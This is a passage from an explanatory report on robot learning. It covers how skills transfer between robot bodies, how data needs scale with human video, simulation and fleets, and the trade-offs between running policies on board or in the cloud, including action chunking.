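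Other robots' data seem to help most when a robot has little of its own. Google DeepMind found this pattern in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) with a policy for three robots: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the humanoid Apollo. Simply adding the other robots' data did little for ALOHA, which already had a large dataset. Apollo, which had the least data, gained the most.

Open X-Embodiment now contains more than a million episodes, but developers no longer rely on it alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used only its better parts and added newer collections, and Ai and colleagues combined open datasets with their own recordings. One reason is that a policy trained on a mix of datasets can learn to rely on the wrong cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel. All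 three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection. The policies had apparently learned to choose a task by how the scene looked and to ignore the instruction.

The cause is that each laboratory recorded its own few tasks, from its own few camera positions, usually with its own robot. Xing and colleagues calculate how well the camera view predicts the task in two equally large datasets that have no views or tasks in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer is

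I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of views and tasks within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one view and one task, C is 0 and the view gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and I falls to a third. Overlap between the datasets lowers the upper limit on I. Adding another laboratory with another robot can therefore make a collection larger without making the policy more general, unless the new recordings vary and overlap with the old ones.

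Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 for this kind of habit. They asked a robot to put rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, the opposite of what their recordings showed. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to keep sorting the usual way.

### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

The training data for π0.7 came from single arms, pairs of arms and wheeled robots, in laboratories and homes. Ai and colleagues added videos that people filmed from their own point of view, web images and text. They also kept data that developers often discard, such as clumsy demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier models. A model that imitated all of this equally would learn a mixture of good and bad technique, so most training examples came with a description in the prompt. Besides the task and the current step, the description could give the episode's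 length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. It also stated whether the commands were joint angles or hand positions. When the robot works, its software sets the prompt to quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. In a test on laundry, adding lower-quality recordings improved a model trained with these descriptions but sometimes worsened a model trained without the descriptions.

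The prompt can also include pictures of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate image model with 14 billion weights generates new ones from the current view and the next step at least every four seconds. The pictures are especially useful to a robot new to a task because they show how its own grippers might hold the object.

The hardest transfer was folding a T-shirt. The folding data came from a light two-armed robot, with none from the two UR5e arms used in the test. Those arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The robot had to make three folds, each within five inches of the intended line. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned a full score, including marks for neatness. With the generated pictures, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts and earned 85.6% of the available points.

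For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators each tried three times. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points. Thirty pass-or-fail attempts can't give exactly 80.6%, but the discrepancy is small. These were first attempts without a warm-up, on arms that are awkward to steer, so the operators would probably have done better with practice.

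π0.7 also wasn't new to the arms. Its training data included the UR5e pair putting a pouch into a backpack and stacking plastic containers. It had data on this robot doing other tasks and on other robots doing this task, and only the combination was missing. Ai and colleagues admit that in such a large dataset they can't be certain what is new, since similar behaviour may appear under another label. They put success on unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot at 60% to 80%, compared with often more than 90% for tasks in the training data.

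The company's older models, π0.5 and π0.6, also did well on easier transfers, such as setting a table with a robot that had no recordings of the task when several other kinds of robot did. They fell behind π0.7 as the bodies became less alike. In one test, the data showed a small robot holding a paper bag open with one arm and putting shirts in with the other, but the test robot was a single UR5e arm. π0.7 used the UR5e's longer reach to lift the shirts in from above, and did much better than either older model.

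### What the small robot can pass on

Some parts of shirt folding depend on the body more than others. The table applies Ai and colleagues' observations and the geometry of the arms to the move from the small robot to the UR5e pair.

| Part of the skill | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes | A folded shirt looks the same whichever robot folded it |
| Order of the folds | Mostly | The cloth largely determines it, if the arms can reach |
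| Where to grip the cloth | Mostly | Hems and sleeves stay put, but some may be out of reach |
| Angle of the gripper | No | Operators tilted the small gripper, while π0.7 held the UR5e's upright |
| Path of the hand | Partly | The cloth must travel the same way, but the arms must not collide |
| Joint angles | No | Arms of different shape need different angles to reach the same point |
| Joint torques | No | A heavier arm needs more turning force for the same movement |

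The last row matters less than it may seem, because π0.7 doesn't output torques on any robot. It outputs target positions, and a simple controller in each robot turns them into motor effort. A standard controller of this kind computes

τ = K(q* − q) − D·v

where q* is the target angle of a joint, q its actual angle and v its speed. Engineers choose K and D to suit each arm. The policy doesn't have to relearn the forces, but it does have to learn how far and how fast the heavier arm follows a command.

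The rows near the top could come from other robots' folding, and the rows near the bottom from the UR5e's work on other tasks. *EgoX* (November 2026) supports this division. Other robots' demonstrations improved performance under familiar conditions for five of six robot-task pairings. Adding the test robot's recordings of different tasks then improved performance under unfamiliar conditions for all six.

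Experiments with video distinguish even more clearly between the parts of a skill that carry over and the parts specific to one body, because a video contains no motor commands. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), a simulated Franka arm had demonstrations with commands for some tasks but only videos of other robots for the rest. It almost never succeeded at the second group of tasks when trained without the videos, but it succeeded 48.6% of the time when trained with them. This improvement did not come from learning the other robots' joint angles.

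Precision carries over less well. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that practised in one simulator and then, with no further training, controlled a different robot in a second simulator. Its success rate at picking up objects was 39.9%, compared with 10.7% for the same model without the practice. At lining up blocks, its success rate was 17.0% with the practice and 13.0% without it.

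### Does it work only because the body is hidden?

Hoffmann and Patni believe that bodies shape how their owners think, so different bodies should need different brains, and using one model for all of them seems contradictory. They say the early shared models succeeded because they hardly dealt with bodies. The policy moved a gripper through space, conventional software calculated the joint movements, and contact forces played no part. They expect that the more a shared model represents each robot's particular sensors and joints, the less each robot can gain from the others. Developers can avoid this trade-off only by hiding the differences between the robots or by standardising the robots.

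π0.7 weakens one part of this explanation. In the folding test and the other transfer tests, the policy commanded joint angles, so no software hid the joints from it. Ai and colleagues had also tried both formats on their two older models, and hand positions brought no clear advantage.

Much of the criticism still applies. The robots in the π0.7 tests were quite standardised, as all had two-finger grippers, a camera in front and one on each wrist. The policy receives images and joint positions but no measurements of touch or force. It also replans slowly. The robots carry out 15 or 25 commands from each chunk before switching to the next, so those that take 50 commands a second get a new plan two or three times a second, and the UR5e about once. Hoffmann and Patni considered 3 to 10 times a second too slow for real tasks.

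The upright grip suggests that the policy made some use of the body it had, although the UR5e's recordings of other tasks may have shown it gripping from above. The robots were too similar to test the trade-off properly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* is a better test because it includes a humanoid, Apollo. Its training method, which aligns movements across robots, helped the two-armed robots but had less effect on Apollo. Google DeepMind suggests the method may work less well when bodies are very different, much as Hoffmann and Patni would predict.

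### When other robots' data do harm

Data from other robots can make a policy worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that simply pooling unlike datasets often had this effect. The people who ran their real-robot tests didn't know which model they were testing, which gives the evidence some weight. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) notes a milder problem, that policies trained on many robots often do not significantly outperform those trained only on the target robot's data.

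Training a policy on varied tasks from the setting where it will be used sometimes works better than pretraining it on many robots. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) compared the two methods on a simulated two-armed robot. After large-scale pretraining on many robots, the policy opened a laptop in 20% of attempts and lifted a pot in 18%. After training on a variety of tasks from the same simulated setting, it succeeded in 38% and 39%. The paper attributes the difference to poor recordings and mismatched commands in the large pretraining datasets.

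A small amount of data from other robots can be worse than none. In *HEX* (2026), a humanoid trained from scratch moved a basket from a bed to a table in 53.3% of attempts. Pretraining on 10% to 20% of a multi-robot dataset reduced the success rate to zero, but pretraining on enough data raised it to 80%. The phone-packing fleets also did worse with four robots and better with 16.

The clearest evidence that a robot's body can make shared learning harmful comes from walking. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared a policy shared by many legged robots with separate policies for each. When the data contained many poor attempts, sharing helped several four-legged robots but made the two-legged Unitree H1 and G1 perform much worse, because few other robots in the dataset resembled them. With expert data, sharing no longer hurt the two-legged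 robots.

This suggests that most negative transfer comes from how models are trained and is not inevitable when bodies differ. Developers have found several ways to reduce it. *VLAFlow* (2026) found that training a model on mixed data to predict only motor commands tends to hurt performance, and that also training it on language and on what will happen next helps. π0.7's descriptions and generated pictures probably work for a related reason. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), training on several robots together did not do significantly worse than training on each dataset separately. But nobody knows exactly what carries over between robots when transfer works. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) points out that a policy may gain from copied movements, from general strategy or merely from seeing more varied pictures.

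### How far a skill carries

There is strong evidence that skills transfer between robots of the same model when the training data cover enough different units and settings. Without that variety, a policy can fail even on a familiar type of arm. Kadam and Parsa ran OpenVLA on a real UR5e and recreated the conditions of an existing UR5 dataset as closely as they could. The arm moved steadily but in much the same way whatever was in front of it.

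A skill can transfer between similar arms, but it becomes less reliable. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) trained three policies on a simulated Franka arm and ran them without further training on a simulated xArm7, which also has seven joints. The policies succeeded in 61%, 69% and 74% of attempts at one group of tasks. The paper attributes most of the errors to executing the movements rather than planning them, but friction, worn gears and badly placed cameras cause more trouble on real robots than in simulation.

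The shirt-folding result is the strongest evidence that skills transfer between unlike bodies, but it comes from one company's test of its own model on arms the model had already been trained on. An entirely new robot usually needs its own data. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind can adapt a policy to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, but that moving skills between bodies remains "incredibly difficult". The figures in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) support both statements. On the SO101, a small low-cost arm, success rose from 6.7% with the least training data to 53.3% with the most, and on a robot from the company Dexmate it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%. The previous version of the model reached only 6.7% and 33.3% with the same amount of data, so newer models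 learn a new body faster but still need training data for it.

The second premise is false in its strict form, because a robot can use a good deal of what other bodies have learned. Each new design still requires additional work, however. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence offered outside users its latest models under the heading "Frontier Models for Every Robot", with tools for uploading data from their own robots and fine-tuning the models on it. Collecting that data may be a real burden for a laboratory with one unusual robot, but a manufacturer that plans to build ten thousand identical robots needs to adapt the policy to the design only once.

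## Is robot learning still tied to the pace of the physical world?

A new robot design needs its own training data, which takes time to collect. The third premise, that nobody can shorten this time, is true for a single robot, because an hour of practice takes an hour. But a fleet can practise in parallel, and a policy can also learn from simulators and from recordings of people.

The 96-robot phone-packing run shows how much parallel practice adds. It lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break for lunch, so each robot was available for 6 hours and 53 minutes. The 96 robots were therefore available for a total of about 660 hours, which is nearly four weeks for one robot working day and night. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, an average of 65 robots were working at any moment, and most of the others were waiting for somebody to reset the table. This gave the fleet about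 450 hours of practice.

The gain was that large only because the robots didn't wait for one another. The researchers replayed the day's timings as if every robot had to finish an episode before the learner updated the policy. Under that rule, the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes.

Adding robots doesn't make each attempt shorter. The average robot made about 100 attempts that day, one every four minutes. A fleet of 960 would have made ten times as many attempts in total, but each robot would still have made only about 100, one after another. This matters when the robots have to test one improvement before anyone can tell what to improve next.

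### A gap of 100,000 years

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a much-debated estimate of how far robots lag behind chatbots in training data. He estimates that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported at the time amounted to about one year, and many robots and operators had taken a little less than a year to collect it. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to gather as much data as chatbots have.

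The estimate depends on three debatable assumptions. First, it assumes data is collected at a constant rate. If the rate doubled every year, the same total would take about 17 years. Second, it assumes a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, although most robot policies start from a model that has already learned from the web what a cup looks like. Third, it counts only video with matching motor commands, which excludes simulation and almost everything on YouTube.

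Goldberg does not expect to wait 100,000 years either. He wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and record data while they do it. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one package every seven seconds of robot time. A working fleet can accumulate experience quickly, but that experience can be repetitive.

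The robotics company Generalist gave the bluntest reply in November 2025, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, or about 31 years of continuous recording, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours. At 10,000 hours a week, it would still take about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total.

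The reply rests mostly on counting data that doesn't come from robots. Generalist says that people wearing inexpensive recording devices supplied the hours, and that pretraining used no robot data. With about one hour of robot data per task, its GEN-1 model then reached 99% success on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, while models without the pretraining averaged 19%. If that result extends to harder work, a robot may never need 100,000 years of its own experience. But these jobs were short and repetitive, and the company concedes that some other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

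Roboticists have not settled this question. The Robot Report describes a heated debate over whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering. In January 2026 Goldberg was still arguing that robots lack data on physical interaction, in an interview with Jim Euchner published as *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

### Practising in a simulator

Simulation can free robot practice entirely from the pace of the physical world. If M simulated robots each run s times faster than real time, together they gain M × s hours of experience per hour. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robotics company Skild AI trained its S1 model on more than 140 years of simulated football, or about 1.2 million hours. Skild has not said how long this took or how many matches ran at once. Ten thousand simultaneous matches at real-time speed would have taken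 about five days.

S1 first learned drills such as dribbling and kicking, each with its own reward and a human example to follow. It then played against recent versions of itself, with scoring goals as the only objective, so its opponents improved as it did. In this stage it learned to dodge defenders, shield the ball and get up after a fall. Skild says the resulting policy can play on a real humanoid against people and other robots, but the company has not shown that the training improved S1's performance at any commercial task.

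Simulation is better suited to teaching robots football than housework. Goldberg notes that simulated practice works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. A walking robot touches the ground briefly at a few points and can correct a small error with its next step, while a robot hand stays in contact with the object it holds, and the outcome depends on tiny details of both surfaces.

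Friction shows why small errors matter. A gripper with two fingers can hold a glass only if

2μF ≥ mg

where F is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass of the glass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, pressing with 3 newtons is enough. If the glass is wet and μ drops to 0.25, the gripper needs 6. A policy that settled on 4 newtons in a simulator with dry glasses would never drop one there and would drop every wet glass in a real kitchen. Developers can vary the friction at random during training, but then the policy has to learn a grip that suits many surfaces, including some that don't exist.

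Measuring the coefficient of friction (μ) once isn't enough, because it depends on microscopic features of the surface and can change during the movement. Generalist points out that friction also behaves differently when a robot works faster. Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a simulated shirt needs thousands of points, and any part of it may fold over and rub against another. Goldberg adds that the edges of grippers and objects deform slightly under pressure, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

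A simulator can still be useful for showing a robot what to do. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that was shown a task in simulation and then did it with a real robot, although its pretraining included no simulated data. The demonstration supplied the goal and the rough movement, while the model had learned about contact from recordings of the real world.

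### Learning from people's hands

People already handle objects all day, and a head-mounted camera can record them without a robot. In November 2026, *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues) released 50,000 hours of such video, selected from about 104,000 hours. It represents each hand as a rough equivalent of a gripper, using eight numbers: three for the wrist's position, four for its orientation, and one, based on the distance between thumb and index finger, for how far the "gripper" is open. The model learns to predict these numbers together with about the next second of video. Developers then train it on a robot's own demonstrations.

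The second step, training on robot demonstrations, is still essential. A version that Ma and colleagues trained on both human and robot data succeeded in 13.94% of attempts at 50 simulated tasks before it had seen demonstrations of those tasks. After training on robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 92.70% of attempts in familiar conditions and 84.60% with new backgrounds, lighting and clutter. On 20 real tasks that it had not practised, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success from 20.0% to 30.5%.

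A version pretrained only on human video shows more clearly what the video contributes. After 50 robot demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at four real tasks, including folding towels and tidying a desk. The same model without the video pretraining succeeded in 57.5%. When the researchers changed the tablecloth or the lighting, the success rates were 67.5% with the video and 2.5% without it. Each condition had only 40 attempts, but that second gap, of 26 successes, is too large to put down to luck.

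An hour of human video can be more useful for training than an hour of robot data. In simulated tests by Ma and colleagues, 1,000 hours of human video prepared a policy better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings. *HumanScale* (2026) also found an advantage for human video at equal hours, measured by how accurately the trained models predicted a robot's movements. Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest that variety is much of the reason. Their 1,000 hours covered 547 tasks in 1,442 places, and success rose faster when added hours covered new tasks and places than when they repeated the same ones.

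Finger movements and forces are harder to learn from human video. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that adding human video improved predictions of wrist motion more than predictions of finger motion, and ordinary video doesn't record how hard a person pressed. *FOMI* (2026) tested tasks that depend on contact. People gave some of the demonstrations through a force-feedback device, without a robot. A policy trained on 25 of these per task succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, compared with 70.5% for one trained on 25 teleoperated demonstrations. Recording 50 robot-free demonstrations takes about as long as recording 25 teleoperated ones, but training on those 50 raised success to only 59.1%. With 100, it reached 78.4%. People can record robot-free demonstrations anywhere, in parallel, and before the robots exist.

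With enough earlier training, a robot can learn a new task from very little new data. GEN-1.5 attempted ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip, after a single demonstration of each lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and averaged 59% success. Training on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. People had already recorded hours of data, and the model had been in training for more than eight months, but this work did not have to be repeated for each new task.

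### Learning from video in general

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage. Most video shows no hands at work, or shows them from an angle that makes their movement hard to reconstruct. A model that learns to predict such video still learns how objects look, fall and collide, and developers can then teach it which motor commands produce the changes it predicts.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a model of this kind with seven billion weights. The developers started with a model trained on video, images and audio, trained it further on video and robot actions together, and then adjusted it for each robot. On RoboLab, a simulation benchmark, its versions succeeded in 38% to 43% of attempts, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. Runway's *Praxis-1* applies the same approach to real robots. These models need less robot data than a policy trained from scratch,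 but they still need some, and a success rate of about 40% is far too low for use in a warehouse or home.

Experiments comparing kinds of video suggest that general footage contributes least. *Motus2* (2026) compared three starting points for a robot learning five delicate tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb. All three versions got the same final training on the robot's own demonstrations. The version that started from a general video model never succeeded. Pretraining on first-person video of people raised the success rate to 51%, and a further stage of training on robot data raised it to 84%. Ma and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the hand-movement data from 1,000 hours of human video. With new backgrounds, the policy succeeded in 13.0% of attempts without that data, compared with 34.8% when about half the video included it. Robots seem to lack information about how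 movements produce effects more than they lack general footage of the world.

### What more hours buy

The collections now span a wide range. The largest ones recorded in the real world show people, not robots.

| Collection | Hours | Years | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0*, final training stage | 30,000 | 3.4 | Mostly robots |
| Ma and colleagues | 50,000 | 5.7 | People's hands |
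| Ambi Robotics | 193,000 | 22 | Robots handling packages |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | People wearing devices |
| HumanNet, a source for Ma and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 114 | People on video |
| Skild's football | 1,200,000 | 140 | Simulated robots |
| Goldberg's figure for chatbots | 877,000,000 | 100,000 | Text and images |

In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), AGIBOT's research team measured how performance changes with the amount of robot data. They trained four versions of a model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, and tested each on 100 real tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, without any practice at the tasks. Success on their main robot rose from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. The gains show no sign of levelling off, but reaching 90% would take about 4 million hours if each further sixfold increase in data added the same 16.8 percentage points as the last. This projection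 is rough, and all four versions started from components that had already learned from more than 30,000 hours of data.

Individual skills varied widely around the average. Passing an object from hand to hand had 591 hours of data and reached a 70% success rate. Working a zip had 16.4 hours and failed in all 240 attempts. Straightening objects failed in every trial except with the largest version, which succeeded in 30%. Across 19 skills, the amount of relevant data correlated with the success rate at 0.80, so a bigger collection may do little for a skill it hardly covers.

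Human video brings similarly diminishing returns. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it and found that each tenfold increase reduced prediction error by about the same amount. In Ma and colleagues' tests with new backgrounds, lighting and clutter, the success rate rose from 21.5% with 100 hours to 42.9% with 50,000. Extra video made almost no difference in the conditions where the robot had trained.

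More demonstrations of one task eventually stop helping. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of expert data to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160 hours. Pan and colleagues' restocking robots had plateaued in a similar way. To improve further, the robots in both cases have to make their own mistakes in real time so that people can correct them.

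Precision raises the price further. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations N:

failure rate ≈ k · N^(−α)

Each halving of failures therefore multiplies the data needed by the same factor. If α were 0.5, for instance, it would take four times as many demonstrations every time. For a fixed success rate, the data needed also depend on the error P that the task tolerates:

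log N = a + b / (P − c)

As P shrinks towards the constant c, the number of demonstrations needed rises sharply. A robot that can drop a block into a bowl after training on an hour of data may need far more to push a pin into a tight hole.

### Getting the recordings out

Pooled experience has to travel to the learner. A phone-packing episode takes up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finished one about every four minutes. With eight bits to a byte, the average rate is

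1.58 × 8 / 240 ≈ 0.053 gigabits per second

or 53 megabits per second per robot. Ninety-six robots send about 5 gigabits per second, a sixth of what the link in that experiment could carry. A million robots would send about 53 terabits per second.

Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When one robot learns, every robot knows if they can communicate*, says that the fastest way to move robot data is still for a person to carry it on foot. This is plausible, because the 96 robots produced about 15.5 terabytes that day, which fits on one large hard drive. Carrying the drive for an hour moves the data at 34 gigabits per second, slightly faster than the link. Generalist has built special upload machines and laid dedicated internet lines to bring in its recordings.

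Much of this load is avoidable. The episode size matches that of 3,500 time steps with three small, uncompressed images each. If compression shrank the images fiftyfold, a robot would need about 1 megabit per second and a million robots about 1 terabit per second, although heavy compression could blur the fine edges a robot needs to see to fit a plug into a socket. Robots could also send fewer or shorter recordings. The phone-packing method uses only about three seconds of each failure, or 40 megabytes of images, and a policy probably learns very little from its thousandth routine success. But an operator who chooses what to keep may discard an unusual recording that would have explained a later fault.

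A fleet could instead train at each site and send only the changes to the weights, similar to Hinton's scheme of averaging many copies. A warehouse that sent a 780-megabyte update every hour, the size Pan and colleagues used, would need less than 2 megabits per second, however many robots it had. But every site would need its own learner, and sharing between sites would be slower.

Once the data are collected, a robot model can train on them much faster than real time. Generalist's system can process 6.85 years of experience per day of training, about 2,500 times real time. That is roughly 40 times as fast as the company was collecting new hours of data in November 2025.

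### What still takes time

A fleet helps most with rare events. Suppose a box jams in an unusual way once in 10,000 robot-hours. One robot running continuously would encounter the jam about once in 14 months, 96 robots about every four days, and a million robots every 36 seconds. But this works only if the robots encounter the event independently. A heatwave or a redesigned box affects many robots at once, and a larger fleet won't encounter it any sooner. A single occurrence also leaves only a few recordings to learn from, and the robots that failed at zips did so even with 16 hours of recordings.

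Adding robots to a fleet doesn't speed up slow events. If a gripper's rubber pads take six months to wear smooth, ten thousand robots will produce ten thousand records of worn pads, but only after six months. The same is true of glue that sets overnight, and of crops pruned in spring when the results aren't visible until autumn. A simulator can shorten the wait only if somebody already knows how the rubber wears or the plant grows.

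Irreversible events are scarce for a different reason. A fleet that learned by trial and error how hard it can grip a patient's arm would injure patients, and the injuries would multiply with the number of robots experimenting. Simulation is a safe alternative, but it is least reliable where the outcome depends on contact and force. Generalist notes that its own models' improvisations are "physical actions with real consequences" and can be a liability as well as a strength.

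The third premise is therefore true of a robot but mostly false of its policy. For short tasks that robots can easily repeat, such as packing phones, time is no longer the main limit. With more robots, and more people to label attempts and reset tables, the policy would be better by the evening. Learning about slow or irreversible events is still limited by real time, because adding robots gives the learner more outcomes but doesn't produce the first one any sooner.

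## Where does the thinking happen when a robot's model runs in a data centre?

A fleet learns mostly on servers, and its moment-to-moment decisions can be computed there too. The fourth premise is that a robot thinks with the computer it carries, so the space, cooling and battery inside its body limit the size of its model. This is true of on-board inference, where the model runs inside the robot. With cloud inference, the robot sends its camera images to a data centre and receives instructions for its next movements. The 96 phone-packing robots worked this way. Their bodies didn't limit the size of the model, but each robot needed a reply from a server about once a second.

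### Three places to put a model

The robot in *Pixel* (2026), a system for moving around and handling objects, normally does all its computing on board. It uses a laptop with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Models in self-driving cars also have to work within the computing power and time limits of the vehicle's own system, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A data centre can still contribute in advance, because developers use larger models as a foundation for the ones that fit in the car.

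In the second arrangement, the policy runs remotely and little more than motor control stays on the robot. Pixel's developers can switch to this arrangement by sending the images and the instruction to a server. In both modes, the robot's own computer prepares the observations, keeps the queue of upcoming movements and controls the body. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, explains why motor control should stay on the robot. Motor control turns planned movements into joint torques, often 100 times a second or more, using the latest measurements of position and force. Waiting for a server each time would take too long, and a small neural network on an ordinary processor can do the work.

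The third arrangement splits the thinking between a large remote model and a small on-board policy. The remote model chooses the next step based on the scene, such as "pick up the screw pack", and the policy turns that step into movements. Roboticists call the slow planner System 2 and the fast policy System 1, after psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. The policy runs several to several dozen times for each run of the planner, so a delay of a second or two in the planner's output does little harm.

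| Arrangement | On the robot | On servers | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board | Everything | Nothing the robot needs while working | The robot carries on |
| Cloud | Motor control and emergency stop | Policy and any planner | The robot runs out of commands within seconds |
| Split | Policy and motor control | Planner | The robot can finish its current step |

Anybody with a suitable robot can now rent the second arrangement. In October 2026, the start-up Dream Labs offered its Dream-1 model through a public online service from $3 an hour (*Zero-Shot to New Robots*, 2026). The customer's program sends an observation and gets an action back. Testers have used it in places including Paris, Singapore, Shenzhen and Jakarta, although the published videos are selected clips played at up to eight times real speed. Dream Labs puts the price of a capable pair of robot arms at about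 $2,000. Using the service for 2,000 hours a year would cost at least $6,000, which is more than the price of the arms.

### One request, from camera to motors

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes the whole route for the phone-packing robots, from the cameras to the servers and back:

1. **Shrink the pictures.** Each robot has one camera on its head and one on each wrist. Software at the robot site crops and shrinks the three images to 224 pixels square, which reduces about 8.9 megabytes to 0.45. It adds 16 measurements of the joints and grippers.
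2. **Label and send.** The request carries labels for the robot, the episode and the step.
3. **Wait for a GPU.** The servers take requests from a common pool and process several robots' requests together as a batch. A GPU starts when the batch is full or when the oldest request has waited for a set time, so a busy robot doesn't have to wait for an idle one.
4. **Compute the chunk.** The policy outputs 30 steps of 16 numbers each, enough for one second of movement.
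5. **Return it.** The reply carries the same labels and the version of the policy that produced it. If the robot's control program has crashed and restarted in the meantime, the new program discards the reply, because the commands refer to a situation that no longer exists.
6. **Move.** Software on the robot's side turns the numbers into target joint angles, and the motors follow them.

The chunk's 480 numbers take up less than 2 kilobytes if each one needs four bytes. The pictures are larger, but at one request a second they need only 3.6 megabits per second per robot. All 96 robots together would use about 1% of the 30-gigabit link between the robot site and the data centre. The training recordings used 53 megabits per second per robot, about 15 times as much as the pictures would.

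The data centre's six servers, each with eight GPUs, both ran the policy and trained it. During the 96-robot run, about 95% of the operations that carried observations to the servers finished within 20 milliseconds, and more than 99% within 50. Of the operations that returned actions to the robots, 83% took between 200 and 250 milliseconds. These times include waiting for data and computation as well as travel. Since pictures, which are much larger than actions, usually crossed the same link in under 20 milliseconds, the network can't account for most of the return delay, which the robots probably spent mainly waiting for the model.

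Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each round trip. One on the opposite side of the world adds at least 200 milliseconds, and faster chips cannot reduce this delay.

Occasional slow replies are a separate problem from the average delay. Fewer than 1% of the action-channel operations took more than a second, but at about one request a second, a rate just below 1% would still make each robot wait that long every couple of minutes. The researchers also had a dedicated link, which few homes or shops have.

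### How chunks hide a delay

The simplest way to deal with a delay is to stop and wait. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes 20 commands a second and runs π0.5, which needs about 150 milliseconds to compute a chunk. The robot pauses for three steps after every eight it carries out, so it stands still 27% of the time.

To avoid the pauses, the robot can request the next chunk while it is still carrying out the current one. A chunk of H steps at f steps per second lasts

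H / f seconds

and a delay of d seconds uses up

d × f steps

A chunk of 50 steps at 30 steps per second lasts 1.67 seconds, and a delay of 0.25 seconds uses 7.5 of those steps. If the robot requests the next chunk with at least eight steps left, the new chunk arrives before the old one runs out, and the robot doesn't have to stop. Even with a one-second delay, the robot could still keep moving if it sent its request with 30 steps left.

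Switching from one chunk to the next can still cause problems. If the old chunk steers the gripper round the left of a cup and the new one steers it round the right, a sudden switch could knock the cup over. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that switching as soon as a new chunk arrives makes the motion jerky and visibly worsens performance.

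Real-time chunking, which Black, Galliker and Levine introduced in 2025, deals with this problem. The robot will carry out some of the old commands during the delay, so its software fixes those commands as the beginning of the new chunk. The model then generates the rest of the chunk to fit them, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a picture.

*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) describes a case with 12-step chunks, of which the robot normally carries out eight steps, and a four-step delay. The robot takes a picture at step 5, then carries out steps 5 to 8 of the old chunk while the model computes a new one. The new chunk covers steps 5 to 16, but the first four have already passed, so the robot carries out steps 9 to 16. Without the delay, it would have carried out steps 5 to 12. The delay therefore makes the robot rely on predictions that reach further ahead of the picture they are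 based on.

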